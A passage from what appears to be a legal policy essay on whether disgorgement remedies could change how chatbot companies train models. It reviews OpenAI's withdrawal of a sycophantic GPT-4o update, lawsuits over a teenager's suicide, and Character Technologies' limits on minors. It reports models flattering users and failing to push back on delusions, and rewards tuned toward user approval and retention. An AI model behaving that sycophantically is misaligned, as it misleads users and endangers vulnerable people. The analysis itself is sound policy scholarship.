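### What companies changed under pressure

OpenAI's record shows that the effect of lawsuits is hard to separate from that of other kinds of pressure. The company withdrew HH within days because users complained and mocked it online, before anyone could have won a judgment over it. In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training techniques and system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. It later added that it would test new models for sycophancy and let problems with behavior block a release even when A/B tests looked good. Supporters of disgorgement want these kinds of changes to training and selection, and bad publicity seems to have been enough to produce them.

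OpenAI replaced the withdrawn version with one from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The company chose the March version because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. It remained the default until August 7, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered people less and pushed back more against delusions.

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death, sued OpenAI on August 26. Their suit came too late to have caused the changes OpenAI had already made to GPT-5, although the company knew about Garcia's suit against Character Technologies when it made them. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and introduced alerts for parents whose children show signs of planning to harm themselves. The suit is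 a more plausible cause of these steps, but a Senate hearing, news coverage and California's new chatbot law all came within weeks of it, and each could have had the same effect.

OpenAI then faced commercial pressure to make ChatGPT more appealing. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI let people choose a friendlier personality and announced that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with the chatbot.

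This episode supports one part of the case for disgorgement, because it suggests that the wish for more users influences what a company offers. It also shows that a remedy would have to outweigh a strong incentive, since OpenAI set its 5% goal while it faced the Raines' wrongful death suit, which threatened it with damages, legal costs and terrible publicity.

OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o, despite protests from people who were attached to it. Fortune (2026) reported that the company planned to retire the model on February 13, when only 0.1% of users, or about 100,000 people, still chose it each day. Retiring a model that so few people used can't have cost the company much revenue, so the decision is weak evidence of how it would treat a popular one.

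Character Technologies made a more expensive change in November 2025, when it stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. Garcia had sued a year earlier, and a judge had let most of her claims proceed. Several states opened investigations after her suit, according to the Illinois Attorney General, so some of the pressure from regulators resulted from the lawsuit. Her unjust enrichment claim was one of several and probably among the least valuable, so it is unlikely that the company acted out of fear of losing profits.

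The change also did not alter the underlying models. In October 2026, forty attorneys general warned that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. A court order could have prevented a buyer from doing so, whereas disgorgement takes past profit and does not restrict what a new owner does.

No chatbot company has yet had to pay a disgorgement award, so nobody has observed how one would respond. The changes companies have made so far followed several kinds of threats at once, and most of these changes protected people in crisis or kept children out. Apart from GPT-5 and the new tests for sycophancy, few changes concern how models learn to interact with ordinary adults.

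### What a court would need to know

To influence training, a remedy would have to let the people making a particular choice see the profit from it. This would require a developer to record, for each release, the reward signals it used and their weights, the measures on which it compared candidate models, and its reasons for choosing the one it released. A reward labeled "quality" should come with an explanation of what it measures, since Chai's reward for accepted replies increased retention more than its reward for longer conversations did.

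A developer would also need to keep some users on the old version, in a holdout test. The size of this group depends on how small a gain the court wants to detect. Suppose the average user brings in $5 a month, with a standard deviation of $30 because a few users bring in far more than the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 8% gain, or 40 cents, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would have to keep about 44,000 users on the old version and compare them with a much larger group on the new one. Detecting a 1% gain would take about 2.8 million. OpenAI could keep that many ChatGPT users on an old version, but a small companion app would have too few users to measure gains that small.

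Profits are also hard to divide when a developer makes several changes at once, because the profit from one change can depend on the others. OpenAI found a similar interaction in its April update, several parts of which looked beneficial separately but may have caused sycophancy together. Suppose memory alone would add $10 million in profit, a new rating signal alone would add $5 million, and the two together add $30 million. Removing memory from the finished product would cost the company $25 million, and removing the rating signal would cost it $20 million. If each change wronged a different group of users, the two groups could claim $45 million from a gain of $30 million. A court could divide the gain sensibly only if the developer had tested the product with neither change, with each one alone, and with both.

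Finally, the company would have to report revenue and computing costs for each major feature, so that a product manager could see which part of the profit was at risk. Most companies have no reason to keep accounts this way. A claimant can demand existing records, but not the results of tests the company never ran. A legislature could require the tests in advance, or a judge could order a company that has already broken the law to run them. Courts could also encourage testing by resolving doubts against a company that has no records, as Judge Hand did with MGM.

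The records would have to date from the time of release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and *Rodriguez v. Google* took five years to reach a verdict. At those rates, about 25 newer versions would come out before a jury considered the first.
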